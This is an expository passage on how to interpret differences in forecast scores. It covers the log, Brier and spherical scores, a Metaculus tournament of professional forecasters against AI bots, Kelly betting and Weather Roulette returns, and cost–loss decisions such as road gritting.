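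The sample is small, however. Ten-year forecasts launched in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so fifty launches provide far fewer than fifty independent tests. The researchers therefore split the launches into five groups, with launches five years apart within each group, and repeated the comparison in each. HadCM3 led in all five groups for forecasts of one to four years ahead. This is encouraging, but the groups are not independent, because they cover the same half-century.

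The simulations may also have had an unfair advantage, because some hindcasts of this kind include information about major volcanic eruptions that nobody could have had at the time. In an earlier test, another Met Office model, HadGEM2, did not score better than Dynamic Climatology, though that test had only three simulations per launch and a launch every five years. The 70% therefore describes how one system performed over one historical period, and a planner should expect less from a real forecast.

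### Professional forecasters and bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with bots, AI systems that research questions and submit probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20.03 points. We need to know what a point is to interpret either figure.

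For two teams, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* limits forecasts on yes/no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9% and gives a maximum score of 691, which fits: 100 × ln(0.999/0.001) = 691. An older copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gave the maximum as 996, the value in base 2, even though its formula had natural logarithms. The difference matters, because a lead of 20.03 points is a ratio of 1.22 with natural logarithms but only 1.15 in base 2. The formula and the current maximum both point to natural logarithms, which give these conversions:

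| Season | Professionals' lead, points | In bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.163 | 1.12 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 0.128 | 1.09 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 0.255 | 1.19 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 | 0.289 | 1.22 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 0.018 | 1.013 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 1.003 |

The professionals initially gave about 22% more probability to what happened, but a little over a year later their advantage had fallen to about 0.3%. Wilson found that both the summer gap and the change since the spring could easily have arisen by chance.

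The conversion is only approximate when a season includes questions with numerical answers, such as how many cars a company will deliver. Metaculus halves scores on these questions to bring them roughly into line with the others. In spring 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 14.8 points on 55 yes/no questions, 32.9 on 17 multiple-choice questions and 23.2 on 21 numerical ones. Doubling the last figure to undo the halving raises the professionals' overall lead to about 25 points, a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.22. In spring 2026, the bots were ahead on numerical questions, so the same correction would shrink the professionals' small lead. Some of the movement in the table may also come from changes in the mix of questions, since the two tournaments in 2024 had only yes/no questions.

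The spring 2026 results also show that a mean can hide how often each team won and by how much. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams' gains nearly cancelled out. If one team gives the outcome of a single question ten times the probability the other team does, that question alone moves the mean difference over 99 questions by 2.3 points, almost twice the final gap.

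### A small lead with strong evidence

A ratio of 2 can be due to chance even when a ratio of 1.01 in another comparison is well established. The mean difference in log score measures the size of a forecast's advantage, while the total difference over all cases is a better guide to the strength of the evidence for it.

Adding the logarithms instead of averaging them gives the logarithm of the product of all the ratios. This product is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the whole record of outcomes divided by the probability the other gave to it. The nights need not be independent if each night's forecasts already take account of earlier nights. Du notes that the log score is the only score consistent with using likelihoods this way.

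Suppose one forecaster's log score is better than another's by an average of 0.05 bits per event over 1,000 events. The better forecaster typically gave the actual outcome only about 1.035 times the probability that the other did. But the total difference is 50 bits, a likelihood ratio of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion to one. If one of the two forecasters has the right probabilities, it is almost certainly the one with the better score.

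A large total is such strong evidence in that case because the likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 if the second forecaster's probabilities are correct. The ratio then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of reaching 256, since otherwise its expected value would be above 1. The firm's lead of 0.08 bits a night over 100 nights comes to 8 bits, or a ratio of 256, so the manager can be fairly confident that the free service's stated probabilities were not all correct.

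But this doesn't show that the firm has better information, because most of its lead came from a calibration error in the free service that the manager could correct at no cost. If the manager reads the service's "0.8" as "0.6", the service's mean score improves from 0.73 to 0.67 bits. The firm's total lead then drops to about 2 bits, which reduces the ratio from 256 to about 4.

When both forecasters are wrong, luck alone can produce a large likelihood ratio. Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a true probability of 1/2, and one forecaster always says 2/3 while the other always says 1/3. Their forecasts are equally bad, and each event shifts the difference in their total log scores by 1 bit towards one of them. After 1,000 events, the chance that one of them leads by at least 50 bits is more than one in ten. To judge whether a lead would last, the manager also needs to know how much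 the ratios vary from case to case, which a standard error reflects.

If we take the tournament points at face value, the professionals' total lead in spring 2025 was about 27 bits over 93 questions, a likelihood ratio of over 100 million. The same calculation for spring 2026 gives a lead of 1.8 bits over 99 questions, a ratio of about 3.4, which is very little evidence for either side.

### Zero probabilities

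If a forecaster assigns zero probability to an outcome that then happens, the ratio contains a zero and the forecaster's mean log score is infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Similarly, in the message-coding example, the two people have no code for an outcome they had agreed was impossible.

The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this in 1998. According to Du, Selten argued that anyone who uses the log score makes the value judgement that small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal, and that calling something extremely improbable impossible is "an unforgivable sin". Suppose two forecasters give an event 1 chance in 10,000 and 1 chance in a million, and it happens. Their log scores differ by 6.6 bits, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.0002.

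Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters replace zeros with small probabilities that reflect the uncertainty in their own methods. They cite Cromwell's rule, named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In the Heathrow forecasts, they added one imaginary simulation to the 51 real ones and split it equally between the two answers. When all 51 agreed, the other answer still had a probability of about 1%.

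Du repeats this advice and adds that an insurer who believed a forecast of zero probability would charge nothing for cover against the event. One of the researchers who tested HadCM3 worked in insurance and went further, calling the infinite penalty desirable because extreme model failures have been a major cause of trouble in financial services. The researchers compared a minimum probability to a safety margin in engineering. They also acknowledged that there is no agreement on how sensitive a score should be to very unlikely outcomes.

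These are good reasons for a forecaster never to say zero, but they do not tell an analyst what to do with a record that already contains one. Suppose the firm had given one frosty night a 10% chance, and that this is part of its mean of 0.65 bits. If it had said 0% instead, its lead over the free service would depend on what the analyst put in place of the zero:

| Replacement for the zero | Score that night, bits | Firm's mean lead, bits |
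|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | +0.047 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | +0.014 |
| 0.0001% | 19.93 | −0.086 |

The analyst's choice of minimum probability decides which service scores better over the winter. The forecaster or the tournament should therefore set the minimum before the outcomes are known, as Metaculus does with its limit of 0.1%. The log score still penalizes overconfidence severely under this limit. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability given to the actual outcome by less than 1% if right, but cuts it by a factor of ten, from 1% to 0.1%, if wrong.

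Selten's point about small differences also still holds after the replies. An insurer would charge 100 times as much to cover a risk of 1 in 10,000 as a risk of 1 in a million, so the log score's sensitivity to that difference suits insurance. But the road manager would leave the lorries in the depot at either probability.

### Equal ratios and unequal stakes

The ratio does not reflect the decisions that depend on the forecast. Raising the forecast probability of an event that happens from 0.5% to 1% improves the log score by 1 bit, and so does raising it from 40% to 80%, but only the second change is likely to affect a decision such as whether to grit a road.

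One forecast can score substantially better than another without changing a single decision. Suppose that on each of 100 nights the free service gives a 90% or 10% chance of frost, and the firm gives 99% when the free service gives 90%, and 1% when it gives 10%. Both favour the correct outcome on 99 nights and the wrong one once. The firm leads by an average of 0.10 bits per night, more than it did last winter, and its total lead of about 10 bits is a likelihood ratio of over 1,000. But a manager who sends out the lorries whenever the chance of frost is above 20% would send them on the same nights with either service, so she would gain nothing by paying the firm.

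## A log score difference as a rate of betting gain

Suppose two people start with the same wealth and bet by different forecasts, each dividing all their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities. After the bet, the ratio of their wealth equals the ratio of the probabilities the forecasts gave to the actual outcome. The difference between the forecasts' log scores is therefore the difference between the rates at which their wealth grows.

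This way of betting is named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who wanted to give Shannon's measure of information a meaning when nobody is sending coded messages. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before the public hears them and can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything on each game and doubles his money with each bit he receives. Kelly then asked how much the gambler should stake if the wire is sometimes wrong.

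### From stakes to growth rates

Let the odds on an outcome be the amount that the house pays for each £1 staked on it if it happens, including the original £1. A Kelly bettor with wealth V, whose forecast gives outcome i the probability fᵢ, stakes V × fᵢ on it. The probabilities add up to 1, so the bettor stakes everything. If outcome j happens, the bettor loses the other stakes and has

V × fⱼ × (odds on j).

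Each bet therefore multiplies wealth by the forecast probability of what happened times the odds on it. Taking base-2 logarithms and averaging over N bets gives the growth rate in bits per bet:

growth rate = mean log₂(odds on what happened) − bettor's mean log score.

The first term does not depend on the bettor's forecast. For two bettors at the same odds it cancels, leaving

first bettor's growth rate − second bettor's growth rate = second bettor's log score − first bettor's log score.

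The house may also set its odds from a forecast, paying 1/g on an outcome to which it gives probability g. The first term is then the house's own mean log score, so

bettor's growth rate = house's log score − bettor's log score.

Roulston and Smith derive this for expected scores and conclude that gamblers can expect to make money only if their log score is better than the house's. The equation also holds for any actual record of bets, as MacKay notes.

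Suppose a betting house sets its odds from the free service's forecasts. On the evening when the service gives frost a probability of 0.8 and the firm gives it 0.6, the house pays £1.25 per £1 staked on frost and £5 per £1 on no frost. A customer who splits £100 according to the firm's forecast stakes £60 on frost and £40 on no frost, and ends with £75 if there is frost or £200 if there isn't. Over the winter, the firm's lead of 0.08 bits a night makes the customer's wealth grow by 5.7% a night, turning £100 into £25,600 after 100 nights. This 256-fold gain is the likelihood ratio for the same winter. If the house learned to treat the free service's "0.8" as "0.6", the customer would finish with only about £400.

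The reason for staking in proportion to the forecast is that the log score is proper. If the bettor stakes fractions wᵢ instead, the growth rate that the bettor expects is

Σ fᵢ log₂ wᵢ + Σ fᵢ log₂(odds on i).

The second sum doesn't depend on the stakes. The first is minus the expected log score of w, treated as a forecast, and it is largest when w equals f. Kelly was struck that the gambler therefore "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". A bettor who agrees with the house gets back the amount staked whatever happens, which is the same as not betting.

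### Compound growth and average profit

The growth rate works like compound interest and can be very different from the average profit on one bet. Suppose Kelly's wire is right three times in four. At even money, the gambler maximizes his expected wealth by staking everything on each message. After ten games he has 58 times his starting wealth on average, but a 94% chance of having nothing. A Kelly bettor puts 75% on the result the wire reports and 25% on the other, so each bet multiplies his wealth by either 1.5 or 0.5. His average profit on one bet is 25%, but his wealth compounds at only 14% per bet.

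The gap is far wider for Roulston and Smith's models A and B, where the true probability is 0.25 and B's log score is better by 0.17 bits. A house that uses A's forecast of 0.05 pays £20 per £1 bet on the event. A bettor who uses B multiplies their wealth by 9.5 when the event happens and by 0.55 when it does not. Their wealth compounds at 12.5% per bet, while the average profit on a single bet is 179%. The bettor loses 45% of their wealth three times in four, is more likely than not to be behind after ten bets, and still has about a 15% chance of being behind after 100. Roulston and Smith point out that a house choosing its model by the Brier score would pick A, and so could expect to lose money to a bettor using B.

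They also apply the conversion to their Heathrow temperature forecasts. Against a house offering even odds, which has a log score of 1 bit, the forecasts' score of 0.63 bits gives 29% growth per bet. The average profit per bet would be higher than this growth rate. For example, a forecaster who always gives one side 84%, and is right 84% of the time, has about the same log score and makes an average profit of 46% per bet.

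| Bettor and house | Lead, bits | Compound growth per bet | Average profit on one bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire right 75% of the time, even odds | 0.19 | 14% | 25% |
| Model B against model A | 0.17 | 12.5% | 179% |
| Forecaster right 84% of the time, even odds | 0.37 | 29% | 46% |

The 29% also depends on a very weak opponent. Few people would offer even odds on tomorrow's temperature after seeing a weather forecast. At even odds on frost last winter, a bettor who said 0.3 every night would have gained 8.6% a night just by knowing how common frost was. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which uses Kelly growth to compare ways of combining forecasts, normally assumes even odds, but one of its simulations uses odds that match a base rate of 0.3, which is a fairer test. A seller can inflate a growth rate by choosing a house that sets poor odds, much as a poor reference forecast inflates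 a skill score. The difference between two bettors' growth rates at the same odds can't be inflated this way.

### Weather Roulette

Renate Hagedorn and Leonard Smith turned the growth rate into a game for people who find bits unintuitive. *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with Weather Roulette* (2008) compares two forecasting systems by an effective daily interest rate, the constant daily return that would produce the same final wealth. In the version of the game that matches the log score, this rate is 2 to the power of the lead, minus 1. They also describe a second version, so anyone quoting a rate should say which version they used.

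Smith, Broecker and colleagues (2005) explain in the slides for an earlier talk, *Identifying Information-rich Forecasts*, that it doesn't matter which forecast sets the house's odds. Swapping the forecasts only reverses the sign of the lead in bits, so a gain of 10% a day becomes a loss of about 9%. The slides use a daily rate because total returns quickly become enormous. At 10% a day, a stake grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a year.

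Palmer, Buizza and colleagues report an even larger total in *Ensemble prediction*. They played the game with forecasts of Heathrow's temperature seven days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The house took the Centre's single high-resolution simulation and used its past errors to spread it into a bell curve. The bettor used the Centre's ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions. A stake of £1 on 1 January 2003 grew to more than £10³⁰ within a year, which is more money than exists. That is a lead of about 0.27 bits per forecast, or growth of 21% a day. The result is good evidence that the ensemble contained information that the house's forecast lacked, but it does not show what a real bettor could earn.

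Palmer and colleagues also asked whether the high-resolution simulation added anything for someone who already had the ensemble. They set the odds from the ensemble and gave the bettor a blend of both forecasts. The blend made money up to four days ahead and added little after that. Smith and colleagues say that a user would buy both forecasts if the combination added more value than it cost. A daily interest rate is not enough to decide whether to buy both, because the gain in pounds also depends on how much money the user has at stake.

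Seasonal forecasts have produced more modest rates. Terrado, Lledó and colleagues (2019), in *The Weather Roulette*, built a mobile app for wind energy companies and tested the game at 2,023 places with wind turbines, over 33 winters. Each forecast gave probabilities that the winter's wind would be below normal, normal or above normal. The house gave each category one-third, the long-run frequency, so it paid £3 per £1 and had a log score of 1.58 bits. The forecasts' average return per winter was therefore

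3 × 2^(−log score).

At one site in the southern United States, the bettor's wealth grew by about 40% per winter, enough to turn €10 into about €660,000. At a site in Greece, the bettor lost 99% of the stake.

Even the best of the sites that Terrado and colleagues plotted had losing winters. They doubt that a company would keep using forecasts after two losing years in a row unless it understood and trusted the long-term benefit. They also warn companies not to expect the same returns, because the game assumes that a player reinvests everything in bets on three categories.

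They also found that the choice of score matters. At some sites, the forecasts did slightly better than the long-run frequencies on the ranked probability skill score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories, but the bettor still lost money. When the forecasts had the better log score over the same 33 winters, the bettor always made a profit.

### What the bettor must be able to do

Kelly considered it essential that the gambler be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount staked on each outcome. Reinvestment makes the logarithm the right thing to maximize because each result multiplies the gambler's wealth, so the logarithms add up and their average stabilizes over many bets. Kelly said the use of the logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

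He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At the odds set by model A, any forecast above 0.05 leads him to bet on the event. With a true probability of 0.25, forecasts of 0.06 and 0.475 would both earn him an average of $4 a week, although their log scores differ by 0.12 bits.

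Even a bettor who can reinvest may not want to stake everything. MacKay warns that Kelly betting is risky for people who overestimate their advantage, and says a common strategy is to stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. At fair odds, keeping half of one's wealth in cash is equivalent to betting everything on the average of one's own forecast and the house's. For B against A, that average is 0.2625, which is much closer to the true 0.25 than either forecast. With half kept in cash, the bettor's wealth would grow by 0.32 bits per bet, or 25%, twice the percentage rate that B's own log score implies.

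The road manager cannot divide her stake this way. Roulston and Smith use road gritting as an example of a choice in which the user can't spread wealth freely over the outcomes, and they say the link between the log score and betting returns then no longer holds. They suggest she could come closer to dividing her stake by gritting only some of the roads, if that is possible. Even then, her possible losses would depend on the traffic and the road surface, whereas a Kelly bettor risks a share of total wealth that depends only on the forecast. Roulston and Smith think the betting interpretation has some relevance to insurance and to pricing weather derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to the weather.

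The calculation also assumes that the bets do not move the odds. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) drops this assumption by having forecasters bet against each other instead of against a house. Suppose Bob gives a basketball team an 80% chance of winning, Alice gives it 50%, and each has $50. Their bets balance at an implied probability of 65%, the average of their forecasts weighted by their money. If the team wins, Bob ends up with $50 × 0.80/0.65 = $61.54 and Alice with $38.46. The ratio of their wealth is 1.6, the same as the ratio of their probabilities, so the log score difference still gives the gap between their growth rates.

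But neither can get rich from it, because they are competing for a fixed $100. If a customer of the firm and a user of the free service had started with £50 each and bet against each other all winter, the firm's customer would have finished with £99.61. Beuoy interprets each bettor's share of the money as the probability that their model is the correct one. That interpretation assumes that one of the models is correct, which the free service's calibration error makes doubtful here.

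Beuoy's method also handles forecasts that change before the outcome is known, but the equality with average log scores then fails. Suppose Bob's forecasts at the start of the four quarters are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, while Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the team wins, they have the same average log score. Yet Alice takes $9.45 from Bob if they trade at the start of every quarter, because Bob moves to her view each time after she has bet on it. Someone who can resell a position before the event may therefore gain from an early forecast in a way that the average log score does not measure.

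### What a house margin does

Odds are fair in Kelly's sense if £1 buys a set of tickets that pays exactly £1 whatever happens. With a 10% margin, the same set costs £1.10, because the house has divided all its odds by 1.1. This lowers a fully invested bettor's growth rate by log₂ 1.1 = 0.14 bits per bet. The firm's customer, with a lead of 0.08 bits, would lose 3.9% a night instead of gaining 5.7%. A bettor using B against A would gain 2.3% per bet instead of 12.5%. In three of the six Metaculus seasons, the professionals' lead over the bots was too small to offset a 10% margin.

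If two bettors stake everything at the same odds, the margin cancels out of the difference between them, but neither should be staking everything. Under fair odds, a bettor who wants to hold back can place bets that cancel each other out. Once there is a margin, those bets lose money, and the bettor has to keep cash. Kelly worked out how much. For a yes/no event, the bettor should bet on an outcome only if its forecast probability times its odds is above 1, and should keep this share of wealth in cash:

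cash share = (1 − f) / (1 − 1/odds).

Suppose the house considers both outcomes equally likely and charges 55p for a ticket that pays £1 on either. If the bettor's forecast is the true probability, the growth rates are:

| Forecast | Fair odds, bits per bet | 10% margin, everything staked | 10% margin, best stake | Share kept in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 | −0.136 | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.029 | −0.108 | 0.007 | 89% |
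| 75% | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.124 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.393 | 0.422 | 22% |

A forecast between 45% and 55% leads to no bet, so improving the log score within that range earns the bettor nothing. Outside that range, the bettor keeps only part of the gain available at fair odds, about a quarter with a 60% forecast and about four-fifths with a 90% one. No fixed deduction from the score difference therefore gives the bettor's actual gain for every forecast.

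Kelly found that when there are three or more outcomes, the best plan can include bets that lose money on average, which the classical gambler would never place. These bets can be worthwhile because they pay out when the bettor's main bets fail.

### Bettors who match other scores

Kelly's bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which economists call having a logarithmic utility function. A utility function is a formula for how much a given amount of wealth is worth to its owner. In *Scoring Rules, Entropy, and Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau, Jose and Winkler (2007) study a risk-averse bettor, with any of a range of utility functions, who bets against an opponent interested only in average profit. They show that the bettor's problem is equivalent to finding which of the opponent's possible probability distributions is closest to the bettor's own. The measure of closeness depends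 on the utility function, and for logarithmic utility it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected gap in log score.

Du reports a related result from 2008, in which Jose and Winkler interpreted two families of proper scores as profits in particular decision problems. One family includes the spherical score, and the other includes a quadratic score like Brier's.

The spherical score provides a simple example. At even odds on a yes/no event, suppose a bettor wants to maximize the expected square root of wealth, which means accepting more risk than Kelly's bettor does. The best stakes are then proportional to the squares of the forecast probabilities. With an 80% forecast of frost, this bettor puts 94% of wealth on frost, while Kelly's bettor puts 80%. Starting from £1, the square root of final wealth is

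√2 × (probability given to what happened) / √(sum of the squared probabilities),

which is the spherical score with its sign reversed, times √2. A difference in spherical score is therefore a difference in the square root of wealth for this bolder gambler.

The Brier score matches a gambler who doesn't reinvest at all. MacKay writes a forecaster's lead over a constant forecast b as a payoff minus a stake, which for one event is

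2(f − b)(X − b) − (f − b)².

Suppose tickets that pay £1 if frost comes cost £b each, and the seller adds a fee equal to a quarter of the square of the number bought. A buyer who wants the highest expected profit will buy 2(f − b) tickets, and the profit in pounds will be exactly the Brier lead. With b = 0.3 and f = 0.6, the buyer takes 0.6 of a ticket and pays a fee of 9p, making 33p if frost comes and losing 27p if it does not. (A negative number means selling tickets.)

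Each of the three scores therefore applies to a different gambler, and their units are bits of compound growth, square roots of wealth and pounds of profit after a rising fee. A user whose gains and losses resemble one gambler's can use the matching score difference to estimate the benefit of using the better-scoring forecast.

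## A Brier score difference as an average saving across users

Many people use weather forecasts as the road manager does, to choose between paying for protection and risking a larger loss, while few use them to bet. If these users' circumstances vary in a particular way, the difference between two forecasts' Brier scores is twice the difference in the users' average expense, measured as a fraction of the loss they want to avoid.

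### The cost–loss problem

Meteorologists have studied a simple version of this choice since the early twentieth century, according to Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*. A user can pay C for protection, or do nothing and lose L if the event happens:

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the probability of frost is q, a user who does nothing expects to lose qL. Protection is cheaper on average when qL exceeds C, or equivalently when q exceeds C/L. This ratio is the user's decision threshold, written θ below. If gritting costs £1,000 and an icy road would cost the county £8,000, the threshold is 12.5%. Richardson quotes the same ratio from a study of winter road gritting. On a night with a 40% chance of frost, a manager who gritted only when frost was more likely than not would save £1,000 but expect to lose £3,200.

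Richardson shows that a similar rule covers any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes, even if protection prevents only part of the loss. L is then the part it prevents. If frost would cost £10,000 on an untreated road and £2,000 on a gritted one, L is £8,000. The rule also works for people who dislike risk, if they measure outcomes by how much they mind them instead of in pounds. Their thresholds are lower because they will pay more to avoid a large loss.

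### From one threshold to all of them

Someone who knew the outcome in advance would pay for protection only on frosty nights. Compared with that person, a user who protects on a mild night wastes C, which is θL. A user who fails to protect on a frosty night loses L instead of paying C, and so wastes (1 − θ)L.

Now imagine a large number of users who all have the same L and whose thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 1. Each of them protects when the forecast f is above their own threshold. If frost comes, the users with thresholds above f have no protection, and the average waste across everyone, in units of L, is

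∫ from f to 1 of (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − f)²/2.

If the night stays mild, the users with thresholds below f have paid for nothing, and the average waste is

∫ from 0 to f of θ dθ = f²/2.

Both results are half the Brier score. The person who knows the outcome spends the same amount whichever forecast the others use, so that amount cancels when we compare two forecasts:

difference in Brier score = 2 × difference in average expense, in units of L.

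Richardson attributes this result to a 1966 paper by Allan Murphy.

The equation holds for a single night. When the firm gave frost a probability of 0.6 and the free service gave it 0.8, only users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 would have acted differently on the two forecasts. If frost came, the firm's forecast cost those users money and raised the average expense across all users by 0.06L, half the Brier difference of 0.12. If the night stayed mild, it lowered that average by 0.14L, half the difference of 0.28. Because the equation holds every night, it also holds for a winter's mean score, and nobody needs to know the true probability of frost to use it.

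With models A and B, we can see who gains and who loses. The true probability is 0.25, A forecasts 0.05 and B forecasts 0.475, and A's expected Brier score is better by 0.0106. Users with thresholds below 5% protect under either forecast, and those above 47.5% protect under neither. For a threshold in between, a user of B pays θL and a user of A expects to lose 0.25L. The average extra expense for users of B is therefore

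∫ from 0.05 to 0.475 of (θ − 0.25) dθ = 0.0053,

which is half the Brier gap. But 0.0053L describes hardly any of these users. B saves money for the 20% of them with thresholds between 5% and 25%, by an average of 0.10L per decision. It costs money for the 22.5% with thresholds between 25% and 47.5%, by an average of 0.11L. For the other 57.5% it makes no difference.

### Putting a price on the difference

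To turn a Brier lead into money, halve it and multiply by L and by the number of decisions. With L at £8,000, the firm's lead of 0.021 is worth an average of £84 a night, or £8,400 over last winter's 100 nights. A's lead over B is worth £42.50 per decision. (Under the version of the score that sums over both outcomes, divide by four instead of two.)

A weather service that supplies 500 such users could compare their total saving of £4.2 million with the firm's fee. The road manager, however, cannot assume that she would save £8,400. Of that average, £6,400 comes from the free service's calibration error. It forecast an 80% chance of frost on 40 nights, but frost came on only 60% of them. That error affects only users with thresholds between 60% and 80%, who lose an average of £32,000 each over the winter. A manager with a threshold of 12.5% grits on those 40 nights whether the forecast is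 80% or 60%, so correcting the error saves her nothing. The remaining £2,000 is also an average, and her own saving from that part could be larger, smaller or negative.

The assumption that everyone has the same L also matters. If losses vary independently of thresholds, we can use the average loss. Suppose instead that protection costs everyone the same and only the losses vary. Then L is C/θ, so users with low thresholds have the most to lose. If the thresholds still lie evenly between 0 and 1, users of B spend an average of 0.14C less per decision than users of A, even though A has the better Brier score.

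### Other scores as other groups of users

The same calculation works if some thresholds count for more than others. Let w(θ) be the weight on threshold θ. The weighted waste is then

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ if frost comes, and

∫ from 0 to f of θ w(θ) dθ if it does not.

Any nonnegative weights give a proper score, provided the integrals are finite. Conversely, every proper score for a yes/no event has this form, apart from technical conditions and conventions of scale. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). They also extend it to forecasts of averages and other quantities.

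The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. For the log score, the weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). If frost comes, the factor 1 − θ cancels, which leaves the integral of 1/θ from f to 1. This is −ln f, the log score in natural logarithms. The spherical score's weight is largest at 50%. The table gives each weight as a multiple of its value at a threshold of 50%, and all three are symmetric, so 99% has the same weight as 1%:

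| Threshold | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 1 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 1 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An extreme case is the misclassification rate, the share of cases in which the forecast probability is on the wrong side of 50%. It is common in machine learning and is proper, though not strictly proper. All its weight is on the 50% threshold, so it gives no weight to users with any other threshold.

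The weights explain why the Brier and log scores disagree about A and B:

| Users' thresholds | Brier score, B minus A | Log score in bits, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% to 25% | −0.040 | −0.325 |
| 25% to 47.5% | +0.051 | +0.154 |
| Above 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| All | +0.011 | −0.170 |

Both scores include the same savings and extra costs. The log score puts more weight on low thresholds, where B saves money, and this is enough to give B the better log score.

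No finite group of users matches the log score exactly, because the score's weights add up to infinity. This is why a forecast of zero can receive an infinite penalty. Even if we leave out thresholds below 0.1% and above 99.9%, a third of the remaining weight is on thresholds below 1% or above 99%. Under the Brier score, that share is about 2%.

Choosing a proper score for a yes/no event therefore means choosing whose savings to count, even if the person choosing has no users in mind. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, recommend making this choice deliberately. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where they compared several thunderstorm forecasting systems. One of their example users is a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. The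 Bureau also sends emergency services an outlook that calls storms "possible" from about 10% and "likely" from about 30%. If those services act on the categories, a score for the outlook should put a lot of weight near 10% and 30%, which neither the Brier score nor the log score does.

### One person with unknown decisions

The average can also be over the decisions one person might face. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) applies Schervish's theorem to a person who does not yet know which decisions will depend on one of her beliefs. The weight on a threshold is then the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes she expects if she does. In the cost–loss problem, the stakes are L.

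Levinstein is writing for philosophers who judge beliefs by their accuracy. Their arguments need strictly proper scores, but they have struggled to explain why they should rule out a natural measure such as the absolute distance between a probability and the truth. The explanation is fairly simple if accuracy matters because it leads to better decisions. Averaging the losses from the decisions a person might face always gives a proper score, and a strictly proper one if she cannot exclude any range of thresholds.

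On this view, no score is correct for every belief. The Brier score is exactly right for someone who will be offered a ticket that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Levinstein suggests that the spherical score is a better approximation for everyday beliefs about rain, because decisions about umbrellas and picnics usually depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

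A suitable standard score is harder to find for the chance of a house fire. Whether that chance is 1% or 0.01% affects how much someone will pay for insurance, so very low thresholds should get a lot of weight, as they do under the log score. But whether it is one in a million or one in ten million affects almost none of their decisions, and the log score still counts that difference as a large error.

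### The Brier skill score as a share of the possible saving

A user who knows only the long-run frequency b will always protect if their threshold is below b and never protect if it is above. Meteorologists define a forecast's relative value to a user as the amount the forecast saves them compared with this policy, divided by the amount a perfect forecast would save them.

In units of L, a perfect forecast would save θ(1 − b) per night for a user whose threshold is below b, and b(1 − θ) for one whose threshold is above it. With thresholds spread evenly, the average is b(1 − b)/2, which is half the Brier score of a constant forecast of b. The average saving from the actual forecast is half its Brier lead over that constant forecast. Dividing one by the other gives

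Brier skill score = total saving / total saving from a perfect forecast.

Last winter, a perfect forecast would have saved users an average of 0.105L a night. The free service saved them an average of 0.022L, and its skill score is the ratio of the two savings, 21%.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) state the result more loosely, as the average of the relative values over all thresholds. That is true only if each user's relative value is weighted by what a perfect forecast would save that user. A plain average can be very different, and for the free service it is only 8%, partly because of users like one with a threshold of 79%. A perfect forecast would save that user 0.063L a night, but following the free service costs 0.076L, a relative value of −121%. In a plain average, that −121% counts as much as the +57% of a user with a threshold of 30%, who has over three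 times as much to gain from a perfect forecast. Correcting the free service's calibration error would raise the skill score to 29% but the plain average only to 18%.

Palmer and Richardson also give an example in money, which fits the weighted version. In their example, if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with a skill of 0.2 would save €20 billion. Their skill score is based on the CRPS, which averages over different amounts of rain as well as over users. The €20 billion figure depends on Europe's actual users having the thresholds and losses that the score assumes, which nobody has shown.

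### Whether a Brier difference has a meaning

Du and the researchers who tested HadCM3 found a clear interpretation only for the log score, but Palmer and Richardson call their skill score "perhaps the simplest single measure of the overall value" of a forecasting system.

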